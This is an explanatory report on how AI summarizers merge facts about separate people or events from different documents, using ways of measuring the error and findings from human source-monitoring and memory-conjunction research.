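# How AI Summarizers Blend Separate Documents, Compared with Human Source Monitoring

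## What it means to conflate documents

Conflation is an error that AI systems make when they summarize several documents at once. The summary combines details from separate sources into a claim that the sources don't support, either individually or together. Each detail appears in some document, so a reader who checks the details one at a time can miss the error. Psychologists have studied similar errors in people for decades. They use the term "source monitoring" for the processes people use to judge where a memory or belief came from, and "conjunction error" for when someone believes they remember a new item that is made from parts of separate experiences.

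As a minimal example, suppose document A is about Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau who reported a valve leak on 3 May, and document B is about a different Clara Voss, an inspector in Ulm who was suspended on 9 May. A language model conflates the documents if it summarizes them as "Clara Voss was suspended after reporting a leak."

The individual facts in the sentence are correct. A Clara Voss reported a leak, a Clara Voss faced suspension, and "after" is accurate because 3 May comes before 9 May. But neither document establishes that they are the same woman, and the sentence makes them one person by giving both verbs the same subject. It also suggests that an engineer was punished for raising a safety problem. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, treat this kind of suggestion as a separate error, causal fabrication, and provoke it with source texts built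 on the pattern "A happened. Separately, B happened." Even if both documents concerned one woman, the summary would have the order of events right but no support for the suggestion of retaliation.

A real case has the same structure. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama 2 chat model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name that belongs to a swimmer and to an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the footballer's year of death, 1970, as facts about one man. A common measure of accuracy, FActScore, gave the paragraph full marks. FActScore splits a text *y* into a set of atomic facts, *A*, and counts the share that a body of reference text *C* supports:

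$$\text{FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

Since Wikipedia as a whole supports both dates, both pass. Chiang and Lee's remedy is to sort the facts into groups *A*ᵢ first, putting together whatever a reader without prior knowledge would take to be about one individual. They then find the real person who best fits each group and check the whole group against that person's page, *C*ᵢ, alone:

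$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbb{1}[C_i \text{ supports } a]$$

The Voss sentence contains two facts, the report and the suspension, and a reader would take both to be about the same person. Its FActScore is 2/2, but its D-FActScore is 1/2, whichever Clara Voss the checker picks. Invented facts could also lower D-FActScore, so the gap between the two scores is a better sign of conflation. The gap reflects facts that are true of somebody but false of the person in the text.

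Checking a claim in isolation also fails for a simpler reason. "Clara Voss was suspended" is not definitely true or false until someone specifies which Clara Voss it refers to. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding just enough identifying detail for each claim to stand alone. Adding that detail to the summary would expose the error, because neither document supports the claim that "Clara Voss, the inspector in Ulm, was suspended after reporting a leak."

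### Four statements that are not conflation

The same two documents can give rise to other errors, and to a correct summary that draws on both.

| Sentence in the summary | Kind |
|---|---|
| "Clara Voss was suspended after reporting a leak." | Conflation |
| "According to document B, an engineer in Lindau named Clara Voss reported a valve leak." | Source misattribution |
| "Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau, reported a valve leak that injured two colleagues." | Fabrication |
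| "Clara Voss, an engineer in the Bavarian town of Lindau, reported a valve leak." | Intrusion of parametric knowledge |
| "The documents concern two women named Clara Voss: an engineer in Lindau, who reported a valve leak on 3 May, and an inspector in Ulm, suspended six days later." | Legitimate synthesis |

Source misattribution credits a correct detail to the wrong source. Removing the credit shows whether an error is misattribution or conflation. Without "According to document B", the second sentence accurately reports document A. A conflated sentence is false without credits and remains false with accurate ones. A writer could correctly cite document A for the leak and document B for the suspension, and the sentence would still be false.

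A reader can detect fabrication by looking for each detail in all of the documents. The two injured colleagues appear in neither document, whereas every part of the conflated sentence appears in at least one. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) defines the distinction formally for AI agents, which are systems that gather information over several steps before they answer. In its terms, the anchor is the entity that an answer is about. A claim is a cross-entity misattribution, which this report calls conflation, when the evidence about the anchor does not support it but the evidence about another entity does. A claim is a pure hallucination when its content has no identifiable source and contradicts nothing observed about the anchor. If the anchor is the Lindau engineer, "suspended" is a cross-entity misattribution and "injured two colleagues" is a pure hallucination. The paper also counts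 the user's own request as a possible source. If someone asks what happened to "the engineer suspended in May", the answer may repeat that premise as a fact about the engineer.

The description of Lindau as Bavarian is harder to classify. It is true, but neither document mentions it; the model learned it in training. By the definition, it is also a fabrication because it appears in none of the sources, and in the summary it looks the same as an invented detail. *CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for judging citations, has annotators attribute a sentence to the model's own knowledge only if they cannot find its content in, or reasonably infer it from, the question, the retrieved passages or the rest of the answer. That category includes any unsupported fact, whether learned or made up. The scheme also judges whole sentences and counts a partly supported sentence as supported, so it would miss a single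 unsupported adjective. A better test checks each detail separately by repeating the request without the documents. If the model still places Lindau in Bavaria, the fact came from training. Conflation does not appear in that test, because without the documents the model has no leak and suspension to combine.

Legitimate synthesis needs the most care because it also produces statements that no single document contains. For example, "six days later" is in neither text but follows from the two dates. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a usable test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement passes if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, …" followed by the statement, where P is the relevant parts of the sources taken together. P may consist of several passages, and getting from P to the statement may involve reasoning or arithmetic.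 In their example, a passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, so a system may state that he was 25 at the time of the release. Rashkin and colleagues point out that even this inference requires the listener to accept that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Synthesis and conflation both depend on an assumption about identity like this one, but the sources support it only in synthesis.

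A good answer about people who share a name also has to show the reader which facts belong to whom. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about several people called Judge Day and asked which state Judge Day was born in. They count an answer as complete only if it pairs each judge's full name with the right state. A partial answer does this for some of the judges, an ambiguous one gives a single state without indicating which judge it refers to, and a merged one lists several states without indicating which judge was born in each. This "merged" category is a little wider than conflation, because a list of states can mislead without asserting that one man was born in all of them.

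Published studies use quite different terms, which matters when comparing error rates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists conflation of facts separately from misattribution, much as this report does. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) uses one category, misattribution, for details credited to the wrong passage, separate cases merged into one, and facts moved from one entity to another. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) counts any point in a summary that matches none of its reference points as hallucinated, so an accurate remark off the requested topic raises the rate. None of these counts can be used as a count of conflation.

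### Events, and people whom the documents do not identify

A summarizer can merge two events just as it can merge two people, and events seldom have names to tell them apart. Suppose one article describes a tanker lorry that overturned near Ulm on 12 March, injuring three people, and another describes one that overturned near Memmingen on 14 March, closing the road for nine hours. A summary that merges them describes an accident that never happened: "A tanker lorry overturned in March, injuring three people and closing the road for nine hours."

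In *Identity and Granularity of Events in Text*, Vossen and Cybulska (2017) say that two descriptions refer to the same event if the actions happen at the same time and place and involve the same participants. The lorries don't meet this test because the times and places differ. The same two researchers built ECB+, a collection of news articles for testing whether software can make this distinction, and deliberately included pairs of similar but separate events. *Sequential Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (2021) cites two magnitude 6.1 earthquakes in Indonesia, in 2009 and 2013, and *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora* (2020) cites bank explosions in Oregon in 2008 and in Athens in 2012.

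The test has an obvious weakness because it needs a time, a place and participants, and single sentences often omit some of them. Vossen and Cybulska fill the gaps from the rest of the article, but sometimes the details aren't there either. Details that distinguish people can also be missing. Without the occupation and the town, document A would read only "Clara Voss reported a valve leak on 3 May". If document B were a notice about Clara Voss, an inspector in Ulm, with no hint that she is a different woman, the inspector might well have reported the leak.

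Under the definition used here, the joined sentence is still a conflation because the sources don't support joining the reports, and this would be true even if the model had guessed correctly and the two women were the same person. But a summary that mentions "two women named Clara Voss" goes just as far beyond the documents, because it asserts that they are different people. A supportable summary keeps the reports apart and adds that the documents don't establish whether they describe the same woman. How much evidence is enough to join them is a matter of degree, and Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by letting the listener affirm a statement "with a chosen level of confidence". A rare name and a shared employer might be enough for most readers, while a common name alone might be enough for very few. Test builders have mostly avoided such uncertain cases. Chiang and Lee took the names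 for their test from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the known bearers of a name, so that they had the right answer in advance. Lee and colleagues did the same.

### How a model turns documents into a summary

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model's context is the text it has to work from: the documents, the instruction and, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the response itself as it grows. A 2026 version of that page gives the capacity as up to a million tokens, enough for several long books. Parametric knowledge is stored in the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and is not part of the context.

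Often a search component, rather than a person, chooses the documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, this component finds passages that match the request, and the system puts them into the context before the model writes anything. To produce a biography of a named person, Chiang and Lee's setup searched Wikipedia and gave the model the five best passages, each a hundred words long. A search by name tends to return passages about different people with the same name, and cutting articles into short passages can separate a name from the details that show which person it refers to.

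Each token in the network has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that this state starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and that a stack of layers then adds to it. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then another component processes each position separately. Attention is therefore the only way information can move between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally. Researchers often treat a state as a point in a high-dimensional space, where certain directions represent features such as a particular bridge or profession. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models represent more features than a layer has neurons, so the directions overlap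 and activating one feature slightly activates others.

An attention head performs a weighted look-back. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, here without its final projection:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head computes a query *q* from the state at the current position *t*, and a key *k* and a value *v* from the state at each position up to and including *t*. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight *w* on its value. The constant *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The result is a weighted average of the values. One token may have so much weight that the others hardly count, or the average may mix values from both documents. Mixing is normal and useful, because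 no model could work out "six days later" without it.

The model can look back only at earlier tokens. In the phrase "Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau", the state at "Voss" cannot contain the occupation or the town, because those tokens come later. The model therefore has to link the name to the description at later positions, and researchers call this link binding. When the same name appears in document B, its tokens are identical to those in document A, and the network can distinguish them only by their position and by what it has gathered from the preceding text.

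At the last position, the final layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system selects one of the likely tokens, appends it to the context, and repeats the process. Each choice constrains later ones. Once the summary reads "Clara Voss was suspended after", the sentence has to continue with an earlier event, and the two documents contain only one.

The system joins document A, document B and the instruction into a single sequence of tokens, and no part of its architecture corresponds to a document. Developers do mark the boundaries between documents. Chiang and Lee put a number and a title before each passage, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends paired tags around each document, with a nested tag for its source. These markers are themselves text, however. A model can learn to use them, and presumably does, but the standard design doesn't stop an attention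 head at a token in document B from drawing on document A.

### A text in view and a text recalled

The comparison with human memory also reaches its limit here. A person who recalls two newspaper reports no longer has them in view and must judge from memory which one a detail came from. The model writing about Clara Voss still has both documents in its context, and its attention heads can draw on "engineer" and "Ulm" again at every step. Its nearest human counterpart is a clerk with both papers on the desk who enters one woman's suspension in the other's file. An explanation of human error that depends on fading memory therefore cannot be applied to the model unchanged.

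The difference shrinks in long sessions. Anthropic's compaction feature automatically condenses earlier parts of a conversation as it nears the context limit. If the condensed version replaces the original, a detail may survive without the name of the document it came from, which puts the model closer to the position of a person working from memory. A model using parametric knowledge is closer still, because its training texts are not in view at all. In both cases, though, a model has one advantage over a person as a subject of research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers can observe a network's internal states directly and intervene on them. They can therefore look for the link between "Voss" and "Ulm" at the token where the summary goes wrong.

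## Experiments on how people judge where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, gave the account that most later experiments start from. They propose that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like when it comes to mind, because the memory has no label naming its source. Someone who has put away the two reports about Clara Voss can therefore remember the suspension accurately and still assign it to the wrong woman.

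People infer the source from several kinds of detail. A memory may include perceptual detail, such as a typeface or a tone of voice, and contextual detail, such as the room and the time of day. It may also include the emotion the person felt and some record of their thinking, such as the effort of picturing a scene. If "suspended" comes to mind along with the layout of a printed notice, the person will probably conclude that they read it in the notice. This inference can be wrong because memories from different sources differ only on average. Recognising a detail also takes less information than remembering where it came from, so "valve leak" can feel familiar without bringing back anything about the page it was on.

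Most source judgments are quick and heuristic. A memory rich in visual detail, for example, feels like something seen, so the person accepts it as that. Sometimes people reason more slowly, for example by recalling that the notice from Ulm didn't mention valves and so cannot be where they learned of the leak. Johnson and colleagues hold that the criteria are flexible, so a witness in court may apply stricter ones than someone telling a story at dinner. An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives examples of failed judgments, such as telling a joke to the person it came from or mistaking a dream for a real childhood event.

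The framework grew out of the narrower question of how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined, which is called reality monitoring. Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of perceived events tend to hold more detail about sensations, time and place, while those of imagined events hold more about the mental work that produced them. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two experiments that fit this proposal. In 1979, Johnson and three co-workers showed people pictures and had them imagine the same pictures, each two, five or eight times. People with vivid imaginations were worse at separating the real showings from the imagined ones. In a 1988 experiment, people imagined words in their own voice or another person's, then judged which words that person had really spoken. They judged better if they had imagined the words in their own voice. Both experiments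 found more confusion when the imagined experience was closer to the real one. The 1993 framework extends this reasoning to two outside sources, such as two newspaper articles, and so predicts that people will confuse similar articles more often than dissimilar ones.

### Details that cross from one event to another

In most experiments on misleading information, people see an event and then read a text presented as a description of it. They have some reason to believe the text, so their errors may come from trusting it rather than from confusing the two sources. Allen and Lindsay (1998), in *Amalgamations of Memories*, removed that reason by having participants watch a slide show and then read a narrative that they knew was about a different event. When asked about the slide show, they still tended to report details from the narrative. These errors are close to conflation as defined here,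 and they occurred even though nobody had suggested that the two events were the same.

Lindsay, Allen, Chan and Dahl (2004) asked whether similarity between the events makes such intrusions more likely, using two burglaries, one at a museum and one at a palace. Levy-Gigi and Vakil (2014) report in *The Counterintuitive Relationship between Conceptual and Perceptual Similarities and Eyewitness Suggestibility* that people confused the burglaries less when they encountered both in one experiment, one straight after the other, in the same room and with the same experimenter, than when the burglaries belonged to separate experiments 48 hours apart, with different rooms and experimenters. If a shared setting simply made memories harder to tell apart, the result should have been the opposite. But the two arrangements differed in several ways, which, as Levy-Gigi and Vakil point out, makes it hard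 to know which difference mattered.

Their own experiment varied only whether two sets of slides told the same story and whether they used the same format. Each of 164 students watched two sets of 79 slides, at three seconds a slide. The sets told either the same story twice or two different stories, one about a woman at home and one about a woman at an office. Both sets were pictures, both were sentences, or there was one of each. Fifteen objects changed between the sets, so a key chain might be shaped like a fish in the first and a heart in the second. After a short counting task, the students had to pick the first set's object from the fish, the heart and a new one, such as a hand. Choosing the hand would indicate poor memory in general, while choosing the heart would indicate confusion between the sets.

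Students chose the new object between 13.7% and 15.1% of the time in all four groups, so the groups remembered about equally well. Neither the story nor the format had a reliable effect on confusion by itself (*F* = 1.74 and 0.03), but the two interacted (*F* = 9.98, *p* < .003). A shared format increased confusion when the stories were different and reduced it when the story was the same. The interaction was modest, with a partial eta squared (a measure of the share of variation it explains) of 0.06.

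Levy-Gigi and Vakil suggest that similarity increases confusion up to a point, beyond which the common background makes the remaining differences stand out. They also suggest that people who notice that two sets are nearly identical may apply a stricter standard before choosing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. "The same story" meant that students saw one story twice with fifteen objects exchanged, which is more like reading two editions of one article than reading about two lorry accidents. The ordinary prediction did hold for the different stories.

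Research on children who experience several versions of one event mostly supports that prediction too. *The effects of episode similarity on children's reports of a repeated event* (2019) found that children described a single episode more accurately when the episodes were less alike. After very similar episodes, they reported proportionally more details, but with lower accuracy. Rubinova et al. (2022) explain the difficulty through schemas, the general outlines that people form of repeated events. A schema helps people recall what usually happened, but they must decide separately which occasion a detail came from, and details from the other occasions interfere with that decision.

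One way related memories may interfere with source judgments is by coming to mind during the decision. Ball et al. (2011) tested source memory for related words, including pairs of synonyms, that came from either the same source or different ones. They argue that a word can reactivate the memory of a related word, whose source details then mix with the evidence about the first. Someone trying to remember where they read "suspended" might think of "leak", recall the page on which "leak" appeared, and take that page as evidence of where "suspended" appeared.

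### Whether asking for the source prevents the error

If people often have information about the source but don't use it, asking for the source should reduce errors. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 on the misinformation effect, in which people who read misleading information after an event report the event less accurately. In a well-known example recounted by Nuest, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn. The film had no barn, but a week later those viewers were more likely than others to say they had seen one.

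Psychologists disagreed about what caused these errors. Loftus once thought that new information overwrote the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the memory was unharmed and that the errors came from guessing and a wish to please the experimenter. In their test, people saw a hammer, some of them then read about a screwdriver, and all of them had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. When the screwdriver was not an option, the misled group did no worse than the others. A third explanation is that people remember the suggested object correctly but believe they saw it when they had only read about it.

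Lindsay and Johnson's participants looked at a slide of four people in a cluttered office. Some then read an accurate description of it, and others read one that mentioned objects not in the picture. Half of each group took a yes/no test of whether each object had been in the picture. The rest said whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither. The misinformation effect appeared on the yes/no test but not on the source test. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment, in which they asked people what they "remember seeing" and removed instructions that might have served as a warning. Apparently, many of the people who said "yes" on the yes/no test could have traced the object to the text.

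Nuest repeated the experiment for a master's thesis in 1993 with the same picture and much the same text, but with a week between the picture and the test. The analysis covers the 99 of 186 students with the strongest and weakest visual imagery. Eight objects appeared only in the misleading text, and the table gives the average number of these that students said were in the picture. Each figure is the simple average of the two groups' results.

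| Text the students read | Yes/no test | Source test |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Accurate | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The data only weakly support Nuest's conclusion that source monitoring prevented the misinformation effect. The source test halved errors among students who had read the misleading text, but it also nearly halved them among students who had never encountered the objects that text mentioned. If the test worked specifically against misinformation, it should have helped the misled group much more, but the interaction between text and test was not reliable (*F* = 0.47). A general increase in caution fits the results better, because students taking the source test also correctly placed fewer objects in the picture when those objects had appeared only there, an average of 2.2 instead of 3.5. Lindsay and Johnson had found the same drop and attributed it to the stricter criteria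 that a source test encourages.

The design had other weaknesses. The thesis describes counting only the answer "picture" as an error, so a student who wrongly said that an object had been in both the picture and the text would not have added to the count. The students also saw the picture a week before the test but read the text just before it, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Strong imagers placed 1.9 of the misleading objects in the picture and weak imagers 1.3, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. This result fits the older work on reality monitoring.

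Later research is mixed. *Source Monitoring Reduces the Suggestibility of Preschool Children* presented 32 children aged three to five with a silent video and a spoken story at the same time, each with its own details. Children who were better at saying which details came from which were also much better at resisting leading questions. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) found that people made more source errors when they recalled things repeatedly, especially if the earlier attempts had not required them to think about the source. Asking about the source may therefore work less well after someone has told the story several times. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) tested source training given in advance, rather than questions asked at the test, and found that it did not reduce false memory reports.

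### Separating memory from guessing

A correct source judgment can also be a lucky guess. If two sources supplied equally many items, someone who knows nothing about where an item came from will still be right half the time. Nuest's results similarly show that a change in caution can look like a change in memory. Batchelder and Riefer (1990) addressed this problem with a multinomial model, a decision tree in which each branch has a probability, and Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder (1996) developed the approach further.

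Suppose people study items from sources A and B, and then say of each test item whether it came from A, came from B or is new. The simple form of the model has four probabilities:

- *D*, that the person detects the item as one they studied;
- *d*, that they know its source, given that they detected it;
- *b*, that they guess "old" if they did not detect it;
- *g*, that they guess source A whenever they have to guess a source.

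A person can answer "A" to an item from A in three ways. They may detect it and know its source. They may detect it without knowing the source, and guess A. Or they may fail to detect it, guess that it is old, and then guess A. Adding these gives

$$P(\text{“A”}\mid A)=D\,d+D(1-d)\,g+(1-D)\,b\,g$$

Let *D* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5. The possible answers to an item from A are then as follows.

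| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "A", correct | 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.01 | 0.685 |
| "B", wrong source | 0.225 + 0.01 | 0.235 |
| "New", missed | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.080 |

The person calls 92% of the items old and assigns about 74% of those (0.685 / 0.92) to the right source, but knows the source of only half the items they detect. Most of the difference comes from lucky guesses. An accuracy score of 74% would therefore considerably overstate this person's source memory. The same arithmetic applies to any test, of a person or a machine, that offers few sources to choose from.

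Researchers observe only the answers, so they have to work backwards to the four probabilities. In the simple form this is possible because new items reveal the guessing. A new item offers nothing to detect, so the share of new items that people call old is *b*, here 0.2, and the share of those that they assign to A is *g*. The proportion of studied items called old is *D* + (1 − *D*)*b* = 0.92, which gives *D* = 0.9. If both sources are equally memorable, subtracting the rate at which people wrongly say "A" to items from B removes the guesses altogether:

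$$P(\text{“A”}\mid A)-P(\text{“A”}\mid B)=D\,d=0.685-0.235=0.45$$

Dividing by *D* gives *d* = 0.5.

When people guess the source, they often favour one over the other. Someone who remembers a remark about pressure ratings but not who made it may assign it to Clara Voss the engineer rather than Clara Voss the inspector, because it sounds like something an engineer would say. In the model, this expectation moves *g* away from 0.5. With *g* = 0.8 in favour of A and everything else unchanged, the person gets 82.6% of items from A right but only 54.4% of items from B. The average is still 68.5%, so the stereotype shifts errors onto items from B without changing the total. If four fifths of the items really do come from A, the same bias raises accuracy to 77%. Guessing from accurate expectations therefore improves accuracy overall, but it makes errors more likely on items that don't fit the pattern.

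Expectations also affect whether people accept an item as old. Lew and Howe describe how familiarity with a type of scene brings typical objects to mind even when they were absent, and how people then require less evidence before accepting them. In the model, this would appear as a higher *b* for expected items. People would add fabricated details to their reports, and could then use their stereotypes about the sources to attribute those details to one of them.

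The estimates depend on the assumptions built into the tree. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete pictures* (Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński, 2023) applied two variants of a related multinomial model to the same experimental manipulation and reached partly different conclusions. A low *d* may mean either that the person never stored the source or that they cannot retrieve it. The standard test makes retrieval harder by presenting each item without a reminder of its source. *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) introduced a version that makes stored sources easier to retrieve.

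### Fuzzy-trace theory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store two traces of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace keeps the specific surface details, and a gist trace keeps the meaning. After hearing the words "bed", "rest" and "awake", many people falsely remember "sleep" because it fits the gist of the list. Nieznański and colleagues explain that a verbatim trace can prevent this error, because someone who clearly recalls hearing "rest" can reject "sleep" as a different word. A strong gist can also create "phantom recollection", in which a person seems to recall details of an item's presentation although nobody presented it.

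On this account, a person may accept several versions of an event that cannot all be true. *Deep distortions in faces and places* (Bialer and Brainerd, 2025) gives the example of a witness to a robbery on a street with three petrol stations. The witness knows there was only one robbery but remembers just the gist, that it happened at a petrol station. The witness says yes when asked whether it was the BP station, and would also have said yes to Shell or ExxonMobil.

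Their first experiment tested this with 118 students and pictures of well-known people. Each picture came with one statement to judge true or false. It might give the right name, one of two wrong names, or a pair of names joined by "or", such as "This is Alexander Hamilton or James Madison." Using one statement per picture mattered, because a student who had just accepted Hamilton would be likely to reject Madison for consistency. If each student had a single name in mind, the acceptance rates for the competing names could not add up to more than one:

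$$p(\text{Hamilton})+p(\text{Madison})+\dots\le 1$$

The rates did not follow this rule, and a second experiment with pictures of local places gave the same result. When the acceptance rate for one name was higher, the rates for the others were not lower.

The sums alone do not prove the theory, because students who knew nothing and tossed a coin would accept each of three names half the time, for a total of 1.5. Bialer and Brainerd rely on a further analysis with a multinomial model to conclude that gist memory, rather than verbatim memory, produced the contradictions. They also consider a simpler explanation, that people accept any answer whose memory strength passes a threshold. If that were so, statements whose right answers were accepted more often should also have had their wrong answers accepted more often, but earlier work by Brainerd's group on general knowledge found no such correlation.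 The experiment bears on source errors only indirectly, because putting a name to a famous face is a different task from remembering which of two reports contained a fact.

Both accounts predict more confusion between similar sources, but for different reasons. In the source-monitoring framework, similar sources leave memories with overlapping features, which makes them harder to tell apart. Any shared feature can contribute, including a typeface or a voice. In fuzzy-trace theory, two sources with a similar meaning share a gist, and a detail that fits the gist seems right for either. A similar appearance should instead make it harder to use verbatim memory to reject a wrong answer. Results from Nieznański and colleagues suggest that this part of the theory may need changing. They showed people families of meaningless abstract shapes, then tested them on similar new ones. People falsely recognised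 the new shapes, and by the model's estimates some of those errors came from gist, although the shapes had no meaning to share. Giving each family its own colour increased false recognition only for pictures of real objects.

The accounts differ more clearly on what people would say about the two women named Clara Voss. Someone who remembers only the gist, that a Clara Voss had trouble over safety at work, should agree that the engineer was suspended when asked about her, and should agree to the same about the inspector. Someone who remembers the suspension distinctly but confuses its source should tend to say that one woman was suspended and the other was not.

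Levy-Gigi and Vakil's key-chain results offer some evidence on this point. The fish, the heart and the hand all fit the gist of "a key chain", so students who remembered only the gist would have no reason to choose the heart over the hand. Yet students chose an object from the wrong set, such as the heart, more often than a new one, such as the hand, when the sets had different stories in the same format or the same story in different formats. They must have remembered the heart specifically but lost track of which set it came from, as the source-monitoring framework describes.

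## Experiments on how people recombine separate memories and texts

In a conjunction error, a person remembers an item that was never presented, unlike the students in the key-chain experiment, who put a real object in the wrong set. *Merging of long-term memories in an insect* (Martin-Ordas and Smulders, 2015) gives the example of someone who studies the words "inside" and "consult" and then says that "insult" was on the list.

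Psychologists produce recombination errors with a study list, a delay and a recognition test. In a recent version, *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (Devitt and Foster, 2025), people saw 96 compound words (words like "snowman" and "sandcastle") for two seconds each. They then judged another 96 words, 24 of each of four types, as "old" or "new".

| Test item | Example | Parts the person has studied |
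|---|---|---|
| Old | snowman | The whole word |
| Conjunction | sandman | Both halves, in different words |
| Feature | snowball | One half |
| New | teapot | Neither half |

As in tests of source memory, answers to new words show how often people guess. Answers to feature words show whether one familiar half makes people more likely to accept a word, and by how much. If people accept "sandman" much more often than "snowball", they are responding to the fact that both halves of "sandman" were on the list, though not together.

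### From syllables to faces

Underwood and Zimmerman (1973), in *The Syllable as a Source of Error in Multisyllable Word Recognition*, showed 120 students two-syllable words, then asked them to pick the studied word from pairs. Half of the wrong options combined syllables from two studied words, and students chose these more often than neutral ones. Underwood and Zimmerman proposed that memory keeps a rough count of how often each syllable has occurred, so a word made of two recent syllables seems to have occurred too. They could not tell how much a single familiar syllable contributed, because the experiment included no words with just one studied syllable.

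Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992), in *Memory-conjunction errors*, added that condition. Their participants spent about twenty minutes learning 24 nonsense words, worked on something else for fifteen minutes, and then circled the words they recognised. They made just over three times as many conjunction errors as feature errors. For a later experiment, the researchers drew faces and divided each into two parts, with the hair and mouth in one and the eyes and nose in the other. Students studied six faces for thirty seconds each and then judged faces of all four types. The table gives the share of items people called old, with the compound words from Devitt and Foster for comparison.

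| Material | Old | Conjunction | Feature | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words, students | 93% | 33% | about 10% | not tested |
| Drawn faces, students | 71% | 52% | 19% | 13% |
| Compound words, ages 18 to 35 | 67% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Compound words, ages 65 to 92 | 70% | 45% | 33% | 26% |

The order is the same throughout, but the gap between conjunction and feature items ranges from 33 percentage points for faces to 9 for younger adults' compound words. The younger adults also answered "old" to almost a third of the entirely new words, so the 47% on its own greatly overstates how often they recombined anything.

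Reinitz and colleagues checked whether conjunction faces simply looked more like the studied faces than feature faces did. A separate group of raters gave the two types nearly equal similarity scores on a ten-point scale, 6.84 for conjunction faces and 6.60 for feature faces. A conjunction face also has two chances to contain an especially memorable part, so the researchers tested twice as many feature faces as conjunction faces, which made each studied part appear equally often in both types. Thirty students still made 34 conjunction errors and 24 feature errors, although this difference would not be significant on the usual two-tailed test. The students were confident in their mistakes, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for faces they had actually seen.

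Warnings helped less than the raw figures suggest. When the researchers told a second group that some nonsense words would combine syllables from different studied words, conjunction errors fell from 33% to 19%. Recognition of old words also fell, from 93% to 84%. The standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of item apart is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The group averages give a *d*′ of 1.92 without the warning and 1.87 with it. The warned students were more cautious but no better at distinguishing studied words from recombined ones.

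People also recombine material without being shown a ready-made combination. In another of the experiments, 24 students learned 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and wrote down as many as they could. Thirteen of them joined nouns from different sentences at least once, while only three responses in the whole experiment paired a studied noun with one that had not been on the list. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nouns that come to mind during recall are mostly studied ones, and pairing those at random would also join nouns from different sentences. Still, this task resembles writing a summary more than a recognition test does.

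### Lost links or misleading familiarity

One explanation of conjunction errors is that people fail to link the parts of a memory when they first store it. According to the review *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (1998), people with poorly linked memories retrieve fragments of an episode without knowing how or when they acquired them. Kroll and colleagues (1996), in *Cohesion Failure as a Source of Memory Illusions*, tested this idea on patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for forming new memories. Patients with damage on the left accepted more recombined words than did healthy people or patients with damage only on the right. With drawn faces, damage on either side increased conjunction errors. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus helps to bind the parts of a memory at an early stage. But the damage was present during both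 study and test, so the patients may have stored the links and been unable to retrieve them.

Jones and Jacoby argued in 2001 that people make this error when a word feels familiar and they recall nothing that would rule it out. "Sandman" feels familiar because both halves are familiar. People can reject it if they recall "sandcastle" and "snowman", but if they recall neither, they have to judge by familiarity alone.

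These explanations predict different effects of repetition. If weak links cause the error, seeing "snowman" many times should strengthen the link and reduce errors, however fast people answer. If familiarity causes it, repetition should make people more likely to accept "sandman", unless they have time to recall the original words. *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* (2005) describes experiments in which people saw words twice or many more times, up to sixteen. Those who had to answer quickly recognised fewer old words and made more conjunction errors, and repetition increased those errors further. People with more time showed no such increase. This supports the view that familiarity and recollection work against each other, since weak links alone would not explain why repetition increased errors when people answered quickly.

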